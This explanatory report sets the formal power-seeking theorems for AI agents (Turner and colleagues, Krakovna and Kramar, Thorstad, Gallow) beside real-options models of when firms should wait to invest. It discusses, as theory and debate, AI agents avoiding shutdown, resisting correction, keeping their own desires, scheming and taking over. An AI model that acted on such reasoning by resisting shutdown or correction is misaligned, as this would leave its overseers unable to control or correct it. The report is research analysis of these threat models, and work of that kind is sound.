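# Power-seeking theorems and corporate strategy: do firms keep their options open as optimal agents would?

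## Why compare proofs about AI agents with the strategy of firms

A power-seeking theorem is a mathematical proof that, under stated conditions, most of the goals an artificial agent could have make it optimal to keep a range of options available. Real-options theory, a branch of finance and management research about forty years older, puts a money value on a firm's freedom to decide later. Researchers in the two fields rarely cite each other, but both use the phrase "keeping options open". Because firms already exist and leave records, researchers can check whether real organizations behave as the proofs suggest an optimal agent would.

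### A maze and an oil lease

In the video game Pac-Man, a player steers a figure through a maze while ghosts chase it. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) kept the maze, the ghosts and the rule that a ghost's touch ends the game, but removed the scoring and asked how a perfect player would move under many other scoring rules. In the position they analysed, going left means death, and the game stays on its "game over" screen permanently. Any other direction leaves thousands of situations within reach. Going left is the best move under some scoring rules, such as one that rewards only the "game over" screen. Under most rules, though, a very patient player stays alive, because the highest-scoring situation is far more often one of those thousands than the "game over" screen.

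Oil companies lease seabed in the Gulf of Mexico, which US federal documents currently call the Gulf of America, from the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM). BOEM published the terms of its March 2026 sale in the Federal Register (2026). In water 800 metres deep or more, a winning bidder has ten years to start producing. It pays at least $100 an acre up front, annual rent of $11 an acre, rising to $16 from the sixth year, and a 12.5% royalty on production. A block usually covers about nine square miles, so a company that wins one at the minimum bid can hold it for ten years, without drilling a well, for roughly $1.35 million. Bidders often pay more than the minimum. The high bids for 59 blocks in BOEM's *Big Beautiful Gulf 3 (BBG3) Oil & Gas Lease Sale* (2026) averaged about $1.4 million each before any rent.

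According to BOEM's *Combined Leasing Report* (2026), companies held 1,863 active leases in the Gulf on September 1, 2026, and 1,390 of them had never produced oil or gas. Those 1,390 must include blocks where a company is still exploring or has drilled and found nothing. But companies are surely choosing to wait on some of the others, and they have a good reason to.

*Valuing PUD Reserves*, an article on reserves that owners have found but not developed, describes a gas reserve that would cost $1 million to develop and be worth $1 million once developed. Drilling today earns nothing, but the reserve still has value if the owner has years before the right to drill expires. Suppose that next year the developed reserve will be worth either $1.3 million or $0.7 million, with equal chances, and that the cost stays the same. An owner who waits will drill and gain $300,000 if the value rises, and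 won't drill if it falls. That averages $150,000, before subtracting rent or adjusting for the delay. The option value is the difference between this amount and what the project is worth if the owner must decide now, which is zero.

So in both the maze and the Gulf, the move that keeps more options open beats the move that closes them off. But the two cases differ in who is uncertain and about what. An agent in the Pac-Man model has one scoring rule and plays perfectly by it, while the person reasoning about the agent doesn't know the rule and therefore counts across many possible rules. The oil company's managers know roughly what they want, which is money, but they don't know next year's gas price. Much of the comparison depends on whether that difference matters.

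### The vocabulary

Turner and colleagues proved their results for a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions, and the next state depends only on the current state and the action. In Pac-Man, a state is everything on the screen at one moment, and an action is a push of the joystick. How Pac-Man reached his current position doesn't affect what can happen next.

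A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state, such as "turn away from the nearest ghost". A reward function represents a goal by assigning a number to each state. For example, a reward of 1 for one corner of the maze and 0 everywhere else describes an agent whose only goal is to be in that corner. A policy is optimal for a given reward function if no other policy yields more reward.

The discount factor, written γ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that the agent puts on reward one step later. A reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as an immediate one at γ = 0.9, but only about 0.1% as much at γ = 0.5. The main worked example in Turner and colleagues is a world of eight states, in which the agent can step into a dead end, go left, or go right, and the right side has more places to settle. Suppose every state's reward is drawn at random from the same distribution. An agent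 with γ = 0 looks only one step ahead, so left and right are equally likely to be its best move. The extra places to settle on the right matter only to an agent that gives weight to later rewards.

In *Real Options Theory in Strategic Management*, Trigeorgis and Reuer (2017) define an option as a right, without an obligation, to take a specified action in future at a specified cost. The option is "real" when it concerns a plant, a mine or a product instead of a share. They sort real options into five basic kinds: options to defer an investment (as with the undrilled lease), to grow, to change scale, to switch (suppliers, say, or the country of production), and to abandon.

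Exercising an option means using it, which for the lease means drilling. Having time left is not enough reason to wait. *Real Option Exercise*, a study of natural-gas drilling, describes the owner as weighing the chance of a better price later against the delay in revenue.

This notion of an option is stricter than the everyday one. Trigeorgis and Reuer warn against applying it to a firm that starts many small, unrelated ventures and calls this an "options approach", since the ventures may give it no clear right to anything. They also note that waiting is worthwhile only when the future is uncertain and the investment is hard to reverse. For example, a company that could sell its well back at cost would lose nothing by drilling today.

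Corporate diversification means that one firm operates in several lines of business, as when an oil company also makes plastics and runs filling stations. Some of this looks like holding options, because if plastics slump, the firm may be able to move money and people into a better business. But under the strict definition, a second business counts as an option only to the extent that it lets the firm do something later that it otherwise couldn't do, or couldn't do as cheaply. The number of businesses a firm owns is therefore not a measure of how many options it has, though it could easily be mistaken for one.

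### Where the two ideas come from

The idea behind the theorems predates the mathematics. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, presented "The Basic AI Drives" at a conference in 2008. In the abstract, posted as *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (2007), he used "drives" to mean "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His example in the *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) was a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so a capable enough one would resist being switched off. It would gather computing power and other resources for much the same reason. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) added that such systems would spread copies of themselves across different places, because damage tends to be local. This reasoning at least loosely resembles a firm's reasons for diversifying across industries.

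Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the general claim the instrumental convergence thesis, which says that agents with very different final goals will find the same means useful. Bostrom, a philosopher, disliked the word "drive". He pointed out that nobody has a drive to file a tax return, but most people file one because trouble with the tax office gets in the way of nearly everything else they care about. Both men argued in prose, and Turner and colleagues set out to turn the argument into theorems.

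The idea of real options came from the question of why firms don't borrow as much as they can, given that interest is tax-deductible. Stewart Myers approached it by dividing a firm's value between the assets it already has and its options to invest later "on possibly favorable terms". In the simplest case in *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing* (Myers, 1976), a firm owns only one future investment opportunity. Next year it can spend a sum *I* to obtain an asset worth *V*, which depends on the state of the world at that time. It exercises the option only if *V* is greater than *I*. The published version (1977) uses the term "real options", which Trigeorgis and Reuer credit Myers with coining.

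Economists then borrowed the formulas that traders used for options on shares. An early application was oil, where Paddock, Siegel and Smith (1988) used this approach to value an offshore petroleum lease. *Valuing Oil Properties* discusses option pricing alongside another method, decision analysis, which dates from the 1960s. A decision analyst draws a tree of choices and chance events, then works backwards from its tips to find the best choice at each fork. This technique, called stochastic dynamic programming, is also a standard way to solve a Markov decision process, so the two literatures share at least one method.

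### Firms as a test case

Firms suit this comparison because they pursue goals, hold resources, have rivals, and can cease to exist. A dissolved company cannot earn profit, just as an unplugged chess robot cannot win games. Omohundro's argument does not require the agent to be a machine. He told his audience that he did not care what the goal was or how the system was built.

Omohundro also expected competition to make agents more rational, because others can exploit inconsistent preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis can travel in circles forever, paying for every leg, and anyone who notices can profit from it. Firms face this pressure every day from rivals who can profit from their inconsistencies. But Omohundro noted that competition corrects only the mistakes that some rival is currently exploiting. A firm's survival is therefore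 weak evidence that it makes optimal choices, since it may not have met a competitor who would take advantage of its errors.

Firms are also unusually well documented. The date of a lease, the rent and the date of first production are all on record, so an economist can compare what a company did with what would have been optimal under an option model. Turner and colleagues' optimal agents are theoretical, so they have no past behavior to examine.

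However, a firm isn't a single agent with a single reward function, and Myers's working paper already shows the problem this causes. Suppose the firm with one opportunity, described above, can spend $10 million to create an asset worth $12 million, a gain of $2 million for the firm as a whole. Suppose it also owes lenders $4 million, due after the decision. The shareholders would put in $10 million and keep only $8 million after the lenders took their share, so they let the option lapse. This happens even though Myers assumed that managers serve the shareholders faithfully and that capital markets work perfectly. Omohundro similarly remarked that when a collective agent behaves irrationally, the cause is often a conflict between parts that are each rational.

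Real managers also sometimes put their own interests ahead of the owners', which economists call an agency problem. Myers mentions the suggestion that managers avoid heavy debt to protect their jobs and personal wealth. If so, a firm that borrows little and keeps plenty in reserve might look like an agent preserving its own options when it is preserving the chief executive's. This seriously complicates the comparison, because the same behaviour could come from a firm pursuing its goal well or from managers protecting themselves.

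Laws and contracts also constrain firms. The deep-water lease runs out after ten years because Congress set that term by statute, and Trigeorgis and Reuer point out that regulators, earlier contracts or competitors can force a firm to invest when it would rather wait. Omohundro expected an unrestrained system to take resources by theft or domination if that served its goal, and he saw law and enforcement as part of the remedy, as they are for people. Most firms buy their leases at auction, but it is hard to tell from outside how much of that restraint comes from the law and how much from the firm's own aims.

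When several firms could enter the same market, the first to enter can make waiting worthless for the others, so a firm that expects this may commit early. Bostrom qualifies his own thesis in a similar way. His clearest case for unlimited resource acquisition is an agent with no serious competitors. An agent among equals may find that acquisition is not worth the resources it takes, and one that starts late may find nothing left to acquire.

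Evidence from firms can therefore mislead, whether they give up options or keep them. A company that drills at once may be worried about a competitor, and one that hoards cash may be serving its managers' interests. The comparison is still worth making if three questions are kept separate: whether the theorems and the investment models share the same logic or merely a phrase, whether the assumptions behind that logic hold for organizations, and whether firms behave as the logic implies they should.

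The first two questions are about mathematics and its assumptions, so the report covers the proofs first, then the investment models, and then compares their assumptions. The third question needs observation, so the report next examines records of what firms invested in and which businesses they entered, followed by surveys and case studies of how managers decide, and finally experiments, where a researcher can set the uncertainty and the cost of waiting instead of guessing at them.

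## What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner and colleagues use a world with eight states as their main example. From the start, the agent can step into a dead end or go through a left or right entrance. Two states, R1 and R2, are behind the right entrance, and the agent can stay in either one or move between them. L1 and L2 are behind the left entrance, but the agent can stay only in L1. If it steps into L2, it must return to L1 on the next move.

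### What counts as an option

In the theorems, "option" means a whole future, rather than a possible next action as in everyday speech. Every policy has a visit distribution, a tally of how much time the agent will spend in each state. Because of discounting, a visit *t* steps from now counts as γ^t of a visit.

Suppose the agent is in R1 and γ is 0.9. If it stays there, its tally for R1 is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10. If it moves to R2 and stays there, its tally is 1 for R1 and 9 for R2. If it keeps alternating, its tally is about 5.3 for R1 and 4.7 for R2. An agent in the dead end has only one possible tally, 10 for the dead end. A policy's value under a given reward function is the sum of each state's tally multiplied by its reward.

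Alternating between R1 and R2 can't be strictly the best plan, because the agent would do at least as well by staying in whichever of the two gives more reward. Turner and colleagues call futures like this one dominated, and can ignore them in their results.

### The POWER of a state

Turner and colleagues take power to mean the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and they measure it by averaging over goals. Let V*(s, γ) be the most discounted reward that any policy can earn starting from state s, and let R(s) be the reward of s itself. Then:

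POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over reward functions, of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

The formula leaves out R(s) because the agent is already in s and cannot change that reward. The factor at the front turns the total into something like a reward per step. Without it, the total would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

Each state now gets an independent random reward between 0 and 1. In the dead end, the agent collects the same reward *r* at every step, for a total of r/(1 − γ). Subtracting the first *r* leaves γr/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ gives *r*, so the dead end's POWER is the average of *r*, which is 1/2. From R1, the agent can settle in whichever of R1 and R2 has the higher reward, so the same calculation gives the average of the larger of two random rewards, which is 2/3. L1's POWER is between the two, at about 0.59 when γ is 0.9, because an agent whose highest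 reward is in L2 can be there only every other step.

Each further choice adds less than the one before. With *n* places to settle, each one step away, the average is n/(n + 1), so going from one place to two adds 1/6, and going from nine to ten adds less than 1/100.

These figures depend on the assumption that each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. If the agent's only possible goal is to be in the dead end, the dead end has the highest POWER. To say more generally that R1 is more powerful than L1, Turner and colleagues needed a comparison that doesn't rest on one particular distribution of goals.

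### How shuffling leads to "most"

Turner and colleagues' solution relies on relabelling. If we swap the names L1 and R1, and likewise L2 and R2, "stay in L1" becomes "stay in R1", and "alternate between L1 and L2" becomes "alternate between R1 and R2". The agent can already do both from R1. It can also settle in R2, an option with no counterpart on the left. In their terms, the set of futures available from R1 contains a copy of the set available from L1.

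The same swap works on rewards. If L1 offers the better future under some reward function, then exchanging the rewards of L1 and R1, and those of L2 and R2, makes R1 offer the better future. The swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one, so every reward function that favours L1 has its own partner that favours R1. In any complete set of shuffles, therefore, at least as many favour R1 as favour L1.

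For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the four states in 24 orders. With γ at 0.9 and the current state's reward left out, as in POWER, R1 has the better future in 14 of the orders and L1 in 10.

"Most" is therefore weaker here than it sounds. A vote of 14 to 10 counts as "most", and so does a tie, although the extra future on the right guarantees that some sets of shuffles give R1 a clear win. Turner and colleagues note in a footnote that the vote weights every shuffle equally, when in practice people may be much more likely to specify some than others. Several objections to the theorems start from that footnote.

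### Any degree of patience, or unlimited patience

Two of the paper's results concern what an agent should do, under different conditions. One, Proposition 6.9, covers keeping options open. If the futures available after going right contain a copy of those after going left, then going right is optimal for most reward functions and gives at least as much POWER for most of them. This holds at every discount factor from 0 to 1. The result also requires that the agent has no other way to reach the states on either side, and the part about POWER requires that going left doesn't lead back to the start.

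The symmetry has to be exact, including the timing. Suppose the corridor on the right were one step longer than the corridor on the left. A future such as "one step in the entrance, then L1 forever" would no longer have a counterpart on the right, and the proposition wouldn't apply, even though the right would still have more places to settle. Turner and colleagues say these symmetries are hard to satisfy. They expect the result to help in some cases, such as a robot crossing a room with a vase in it. Breaking the vase straight away removes possibilities and adds none, so most goals should favour leaving it intact for now.

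Theorem 6.13 holds even when timing differs, but only because it concerns average reward per step over an endless future. In this limit of unlimited patience, the agent cares only about where it ends up, not about rewards along the way. In the eight-state world, it could end up in the dead end, L1, R1 or R2, or alternate forever on one side. If one set of such endings contains a copy of another set, and neither shares states with the remaining endings that matter, then most reward functions favour the larger set. This condition is easier to meet because real environments often have repeated parts, such as three similar rooms in a building.

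Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to a single state where the agent could stay forever. If there are other such states, agents with unlimited patience tend not to end up in that one. For example, if rewards are random and independent, the dead end is the best place to finish at most a quarter of the time, because its reward has to be higher than those of L1, R1 and R2.

A robot with unlimited patience may still pass through the middle of a room, though it probably won't settle there. But it can't leave shutdown once it enters, so agents that tend not to end up in shutdown must tend to avoid it altogether. The Pac-Man result relies on this argument.

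Of these theorems, only the average-reward results need unlimited patience. Proposition 6.9 also holds for an impatient agent, such as one with γ = 0.5. The common belief that all the theorems need an unbounded horizon may come from early versions of the work. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, a post from that period, the claim that most agents stay alive in Pac-Man holds only for an agent at the limit of farsightedness, and that condition still applies to Pac-Man.

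The belief is partly true, because these models have no final time step. An agent with γ = 0.5 has infinitely many steps ahead of it but gives almost no weight to rewards at most of them. Discounting in this way is different from having a deadline, which Turner considered in a later paper.

### When POWER is a detour

Optimal agents do not necessarily seek POWER. Turner and colleagues prove this with a small environment, and *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* illustrates it with a story. Someone can go to college and then choose between two careers, or go to trade school for a third career, with college still open afterwards. Trade school has more POWER (3/4, against 2/3 for college) because it leads to all three careers and college leads to only two. But if each career is equally likely to be the best one, the best career requires college two times out of three, and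 going there directly is then optimal. In Turner and colleagues' environment, the move with less POWER is likewise optimal with probability 2/3.

POWER averages how much an agent could gain, while the other measure is the share of reward functions for which a move is best. So there is no theorem that optimal agents go to the most powerful state within reach. The results cover choices where the agent must give up one set of futures to get another.

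POWER also assumes that the agent plays optimally. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say that the buyer has the power to win. They also describe an agent that can go left, where two final states are easy to find, or right, where there are three but only one is easy to find. Each of the other two lies behind a single action out of 10^(10^10). If the agent cares only about the final state and rewards are random as before, an optimal agent can expect a reward of 3/4 on the right and 2/3 on the left. An agent that hasn't found the two hidden actions can expect 1/2 on the right and 2/3 on the left. So an agent of limited ability may do better with fewer options that it knows how to use.

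### Agents that do not act optimally

No real system acts optimally, but Turner and Tadepalli (2022) found in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that the argument requires much less than optimality.

A simplified version of Pac-Man has three outcomes: death, a cherry and an apple. The scores 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to them in six ways. Death gets the highest score in two of these and a fruit does in the other four, so a player who always picks the highest score survives in four cases and dies in two. The same is true of a player who always picks the lowest score, so the result doesn't depend on maximizing.

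The theorem requires that changing the input can redirect the choice. Turner and Tadepalli call a decision rule retargetable from death to fruit if some fixed rearrangement of its input always turns a choice of death into a choice of fruit. The input could be a reward function or, as in one of their examples, the position of a six-position dial, where only position 1 leads to death. The theorem doesn't apply to a rule that chooses death whatever the input, because that rule isn't retargetable.

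They also quantify "most". If *n* different rearrangements work and never produce the same new input twice, inputs that lead to fruit outnumber those that lead to death by at least *n* to 1. The original theorems guaranteed only a majority or a tie.

Their larger example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. They score the agent only on what is on the screen at step 1,000. Because this deadline is fixed, the argument doesn't need an endless future either. Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, because leaving allows more combinations of rooms, items and points. An agent that maximizes the score of the final screen will therefore leave the room under most ways of scoring the screens.

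An actual learning algorithm might not seek power as an optimal agent would. DQN, an early deep-learning method for Atari games, never leaves the first room of Montezuma's Revenge whatever the rewards are, so it can't be redirected to other rooms. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much better, probably can be. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally make agents more retargetable and hence more inclined to seek power. Their argument for this is informal, but it explains why weak systems might show no such tendency.

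In the same game, the result also depends on whether rewards attach to first moves or to final screens. Suppose that the player has five possible first moves and all except climbing down the ladder are fatal. Most reward settings then lead to the player's death if rewards attach to first moves, but keep the player alive if they attach to final screens. Turner and Tadepalli regard rules based on first moves as less worrying but also less useful, since people generally want a system that can bring about a chosen outcome.

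### Agents shaped by training

Training narrows the goals an agent could have, so a count of every possible reward function may include many that training has ruled out. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) limits the count to goals that remain possible after training.

Krakovna and Kramar illustrate this with CoinRun, a game where the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin is always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" produce the same behaviour. Both goals belong to what they call the training-compatible goal set, which contains every reward function that makes the trained agent's behaviour optimal in the states it has visited. When other researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

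Now suppose the agent reaches a new situation where one action shuts it down, and it can never return to any state it saw in training. Rewards in the new states had no effect on training, so shuffling them gives another goal that fits the training equally well. In this model, unlike in the dead end above, the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once. If shutdown is best under one such goal, swapping its reward with that of a state the agent could revisit again and again gives a goal under which shutdown is no longer best, because the agent can now collect the larger reward repeatedly. If this works for *n* states, avoiding shutdown is best under at least n/(n + 1) of the goals, which is 90% for nine states.

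The swap works if the discounted visits to the other state add up to more than 1, so ordinary patience can be enough. At γ = 0.9, any state qualifies if the agent can reach it within 22 steps and stay there, but at γ = 0.5 the agent must be able to reach it in one step.

Krakovna and Kramar explicitly assume that the agent learns a goal, that the number of states and actions is finite, that no reward is negative, and that none of the training states can be reached from the new one. They also assume that training is equally likely to pick any goal in the compatible set. Their result depends most on this last assumption, because without it, 90% of the compatible goals might have almost no chance of arising.

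### From avoiding shutdown to taking over

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts the mathematics but denies that it supports the conclusion people usually draw, that capable AI systems would pursue power so far that humanity permanently lost control. The theorems concern an agent that keeps its options open or avoids being shut down, which is much more modest behaviour. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Anyone arguing that AI systems will take over has to show that they lack any comparable restraint.

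Turner and colleagues suggest that very patient agents would gather resources at the expense of others, but they present this as a conjecture that goes beyond their results. They also write that they haven't proved that superintelligent agents will seek power. Thorstad's objection therefore counts against those who cite the theorems as proof of a takeover, not against the theorems themselves. Power in the formal sense can also serve harmless aims, such as saving the whales.

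### Dreamland

Thorstad then tries to undermine the counting argument with its own reasoning. He replaces the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states called Dreamland. The agent can move from any state in Dreamland to any other but can never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room, and by Proposition 6.9 most reward functions make it optimal to enter Dreamland.

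Suppose a 50-state Dreamland replaces the dead end in the eight-state world. If rewards are random and independent, an agent with unlimited patience chooses Dreamland more than 90% of the time. It would have chosen the dead end at most 25% of the time, although the two are equally useless to it by any ordinary standard.

Thorstad sees two responses. One is to accept the result, and then engineers could deal with the threat by telling AI systems about Dreamland. The other is to say that a sensible agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad sympathizes with the second, but he argues that it means giving up the counting argument. If fifty states can count as one because the agent doesn't care about the differences, then we can't infer much about how likely the agent is to avoid shutdown from shutdown being one state.

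A defender can take the second response further than he does. The general theorem in Turner and Tadepalli doesn't require every shuffle. It applies to any set of goals, provided that the chosen rearrangements of each goal in the set are also in the set. In one of their Montezuma's Revenge examples, rewards depend only on the items the player carries. An agent that cared only about items would see no difference between one sheep and another, and adding thousands of sheep would leave the count unchanged.

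This preserves the theorem, but it requires an assumption about which features of the world the agent cares about, and no theorem can supply that assumption. Dreamland therefore shows that the layout of an environment is not enough to predict what an agent will do. It is a much weaker objection if there are independent reasons to think that the agent's goals concern the world outside Dreamland.

### What other goals reveal about this one

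Thorstad's deepest objection concerns a particular agent with a particular goal. An agent in the eight-state world might value the dead end at 3, L1 and L2 at 2 each, R1 and R2 at 1 each, and everything else at 0. It would then shut itself down. If these values were shuffled among the states, the dead end would be the single best place to finish in only about one shuffle out of five. But the agent acts on the values it has, so the shuffles don't change what it will do.

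The count would still be informative if the agent had got its values by luck, because other agents from the same training process would then tend to avoid shutdown. Thorstad doubts that luck is the right way to think about how an agent got its values. He gives the example of his own preference for helping an old lady across the street over robbing her. Swapping those two values would make him a robber, but he could not easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more shuffles with terrible results but hardly makes him more dangerous.

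Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this. They write that without prior information, we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour seeking power where their conditions hold, but that we do have prior information, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Their best reply is that trying may not be enough. If only a small minority of goals are harmless, designers may often specify one that is close to a harmless goal but not harmless itself.

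Krakovna and Kramar's second reply is that good training data can't settle the value of states that never appear in it, so even careful designers leave those values undetermined. Krakovna and Kramar assume the values are drawn uniformly at random, whereas Thorstad expects a capable learner to extend what it has learned about morality to new cases, much as people do. His evidence is fairly thin. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused. That shows the model can recognize a bad plan when someone describes it, but not how it would act. There is no direct evidence for a uniform random draw either. The dispute is about how training generalizes, and only experiments on trained systems are likely to resolve it.

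### Later choices without survival or resources

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants that an agent's desires are random and asks what follows. He imagines a perfectly rational agent called Sia. Each complete way the world could turn out has a random desirability for Sia, independent of the others and distributed symmetrically around the same average.

Very little follows for one-off decisions. Given any two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. If she has one chance to seize a resource or leave it alone, she is as likely to seize it as not. If she has four acts to choose from, she has at least a 12.5% chance of choosing each one, however foolish it looks to us.

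Gallow does find a bias towards acts that leave less to chance, if the desirabilities follow a bell curve. The value of a gamble is an average over its possible results, and averages of random numbers tend to be middling. An act whose result is certain is therefore more likely to be the best available, and also more likely to be the worst. The effect can be modest. In one example with three acts, Sia's chances of choosing them are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

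He also finds a bias towards Sia keeping her desires as they are. Suppose she can either keep her present desires and then choose between two prizes, or change her desires in a way that will make her take the first prize. Two of the three possible results involve keeping her desires, so if each result is equally likely to be the best, she keeps them two times out of three.

The third bias comes closest to the theorems. In a game that Gallow calls "Take or Wait?", Sia can take today's prize and end the game, or wait for tomorrow's. If there are five different prizes in all, today's is the best for her only one time in five, so she will usually wait, for the same reason that Pac-Man avoids the ghost.

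But a bias towards later choices can lead an agent to risk its survival. In Gallow's example, Sia can take a safe option, which keeps her alive and ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same offer again. A Sia who chooses a complete plan at the outset and sticks to it is much more likely to play roulette than to take the safe option, because many more plans begin with roulette. In Pac-Man, by contrast, the choice that keeps her alive is also the one that leads to further choices.

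The same caution applies to resources. More money or computing power brings more choices in many settings, but not necessarily in all, so each case needs checking. Removing humans might even leave Sia with fewer choices, since other agents tend to force decisions on her. Gallow adds that "more likely" can still mean "unlikely". For example, people picking a number between one and a billion are more likely to choose a round number like 500,000,000 than most others, but very few choose it.

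One could object that Gallow weakens the bias by how he sets up Sia's desires. They cover everything about how the world goes, including which act she performed, so she may dislike the act of seizing a resource, whatever its results. He defends this by arguing that real agents can have such preferences. For example, an agent calculating the digits of pi might not want to take time off to disempower humanity. Turner and Tadepalli's remark about usefulness supports the objection. People build systems to achieve outcomes, and a system that cares about little else has fewer reasons to pass up a helpful means. The strength of the bias in practice therefore depends on how far an agent's goals concern outcomes.

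### Turner's change of mind

In the abstract of a thesis that collected these results, Turner (2022) wrote that most possible agent goals conflict with ours, so an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction". Turner soon doubted part of the argument. In a footnote to their joint paper, Turner and Tadepalli explained that reward may not work as a goal at all. In many training methods, reward only determines how strongly each experience changes the network, and the resulting system need not pursue reward. A theorem about agents that maximize a reward function may then describe systems that training doesn't produce.

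Turner's *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024) went much further. It mainly disputed the claim that AI systems will probably scheme (hide their real aims until they can act on them) because there are more scheming goals than honest ones. Turner answered with a neural network that learned four-digit addition from 992 examples. The functions that fit those examples but fail on other sums vastly outnumber the ones that add correctly, yet the network learned to add. So the number of ways to have a property is a poor guide to whether training will produce it. In a footnote, Turner claimed to be "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" and named the two power-seeking papers as examples.

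In the comments on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, one reader objected that the people who make counting arguments about scheming don't mean to count functions. It might be better to count the settings of a network's internal parameters, since many settings can produce the same behaviour and training may be more likely to find behaviours that many settings produce. Turner agrees that parameter settings would be the right thing to count, but argues that nobody yet understands parameter space well enough to do it.

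## What option and portfolio models tell a firm to do

Economists who model investment give the firm one goal, to be worth as much as possible to its owners, so they don't have to count possible goals. They can then work out how long a particular firm should wait for news of prices and demand.

### When waiting is worth something

Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, starts with a widget factory that a firm can build today for $800. The factory will then make one widget a year forever at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 now. Next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. The interest rate is 10%.

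Business schools usually teach that a firm should invest if a project's net present value is positive, which means that its expected income, discounted to today, is greater than its cost. The factory costs $800 and its expected income is worth $1,100 today, so building now yields a net $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price has gone up is worth $386 today. The firm gives up this year's widget, but it avoids owning an $800 factory that is worth only $550 if the price falls. The freedom to decide next year is therefore worth $86.

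Pindyck also counts the lost option as a cost. By building today, the firm "kills" an option worth $386, so the full cost of the factory is $1,186, more than the $1,100 it brings in.

Without uncertainty, the advantage of waiting disappears. If the price were sure to stay at $100, building now would yield $300 and building next year only $273. (A firm that knows a project will be worth much more next year may also delay, but that is ordinary scheduling.)

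The advantage of waiting also disappears if the firm can easily undo its decision. If the price is still uncertain but the firm can resell the factory next year for the full $800, building now is worth $414, because the firm collects this year's income and can still sell if the price falls. If the resale price is below $740, waiting is better.

Few large investments come close to that. Pindyck notes that a steel plant can make only steel, so when demand for steel falls, other steel companies won't pay much for the plant either. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, open with a more extreme case, a canal through Everglades National Park. The government can always dig the canal later if it waits, but it can't restore the park after digging.

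All of this holds even if the firm doesn't dislike risk. Pindyck supposes that the firm could build now and sell its widgets in advance on a futures market, which would protect it from a change in price. Building now would still be worth $300 and waiting $386.

He also reaches $386 by the method traders use to value share options. Someone who owns the right to build and has sold 8.5 borrowed widgets will owe a net $425 next year whether the price rises or falls. Since this combination carries no risk, it must earn the ordinary interest rate, and only one value of the option makes that true. The method requires a tradable asset whose price moves with the project's value. Oil and copper projects have one, but a wholly new product may not. In that case, no theory determines the right discount rate, and the firm has to choose one.

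By the same arithmetic, the firm should build at once if the factory cost less than $642 or if the chance of a price rise were above 88%.

### How far above cost?

Real prices keep changing after the first year. In McDonald and Siegel's model, published in 1986, a project's value, V, keeps changing indefinitely by random percentages. The volatility, σ, is the standard deviation of these changes over a year, and it stays constant. The firm can pay a fixed cost, I, at any time to receive the project. This became the standard model of waiting to invest, and Dixit and Pindyck set it out in their 1994 book on investment. According to Dias, in *Investment hysteresis under stochastic interest rates*, the book describes most large investments as at least partly irreversible, with uncertain rewards and some leeway for firms over timing.

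Suppose the firm decides to invest when V first reaches some target, V\*. It will then gain V\* − I. A higher target means a larger gain but a longer wait, and V might never get there. McDonald and Siegel show that, averaged over all the paths V could take, a dollar that arrives when V hits the target is worth (V/V\*)^β dollars today. So the plan is worth:

(V\* − I) × (V/V\*)^β

The target that makes this as large as possible is:

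V\* = β/(β − 1) × I

and β depends on three numbers:

β = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √( [(r − δ)/σ² − 1/2]² + 2r/σ² )

Here r is the risk-free interest rate and δ is the payout rate, the income a finished project yields each year as a share of its value. Pindyck compares this income to the rent from an apartment building. Someone who has only the right to build it collects no rent, so δ measures the cost of waiting.

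If r and δ are both 4% and volatility is 20%, β is 2 and the firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. For a project that costs $100 million and is currently worth the same, that means waiting until its value reaches $200 million. The firm then gains $100 million by investing, which is worth $25 million today. If it instead plans to invest at $150 million, it will gain $50 million, worth about $22 million today. Waiting for $300 million is also worth about $22 million today. A firm that chooses either of these targets loses only about a ninth of the option's value, which matters for anyone checking whether firms follow the rule.

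At 40% volatility, β is about 1.37 and the multiple rises to about 3.7. Pindyck considers a volatility of 20% or 30% conservative for many projects.

Managers usually think in terms of a hurdle rate, the minimum return a firm requires to approve a project. If a project pays out 4% of its value each year and the firm waits until the value is twice the cost, the first year's income is 8% of the cost. If the firm waits until the value is 3.7 times the cost, that income is about 15%. A firm that can raise money at 4% may therefore be right to turn down a project that returns 7%, even though it would accept the project under the textbook rule.

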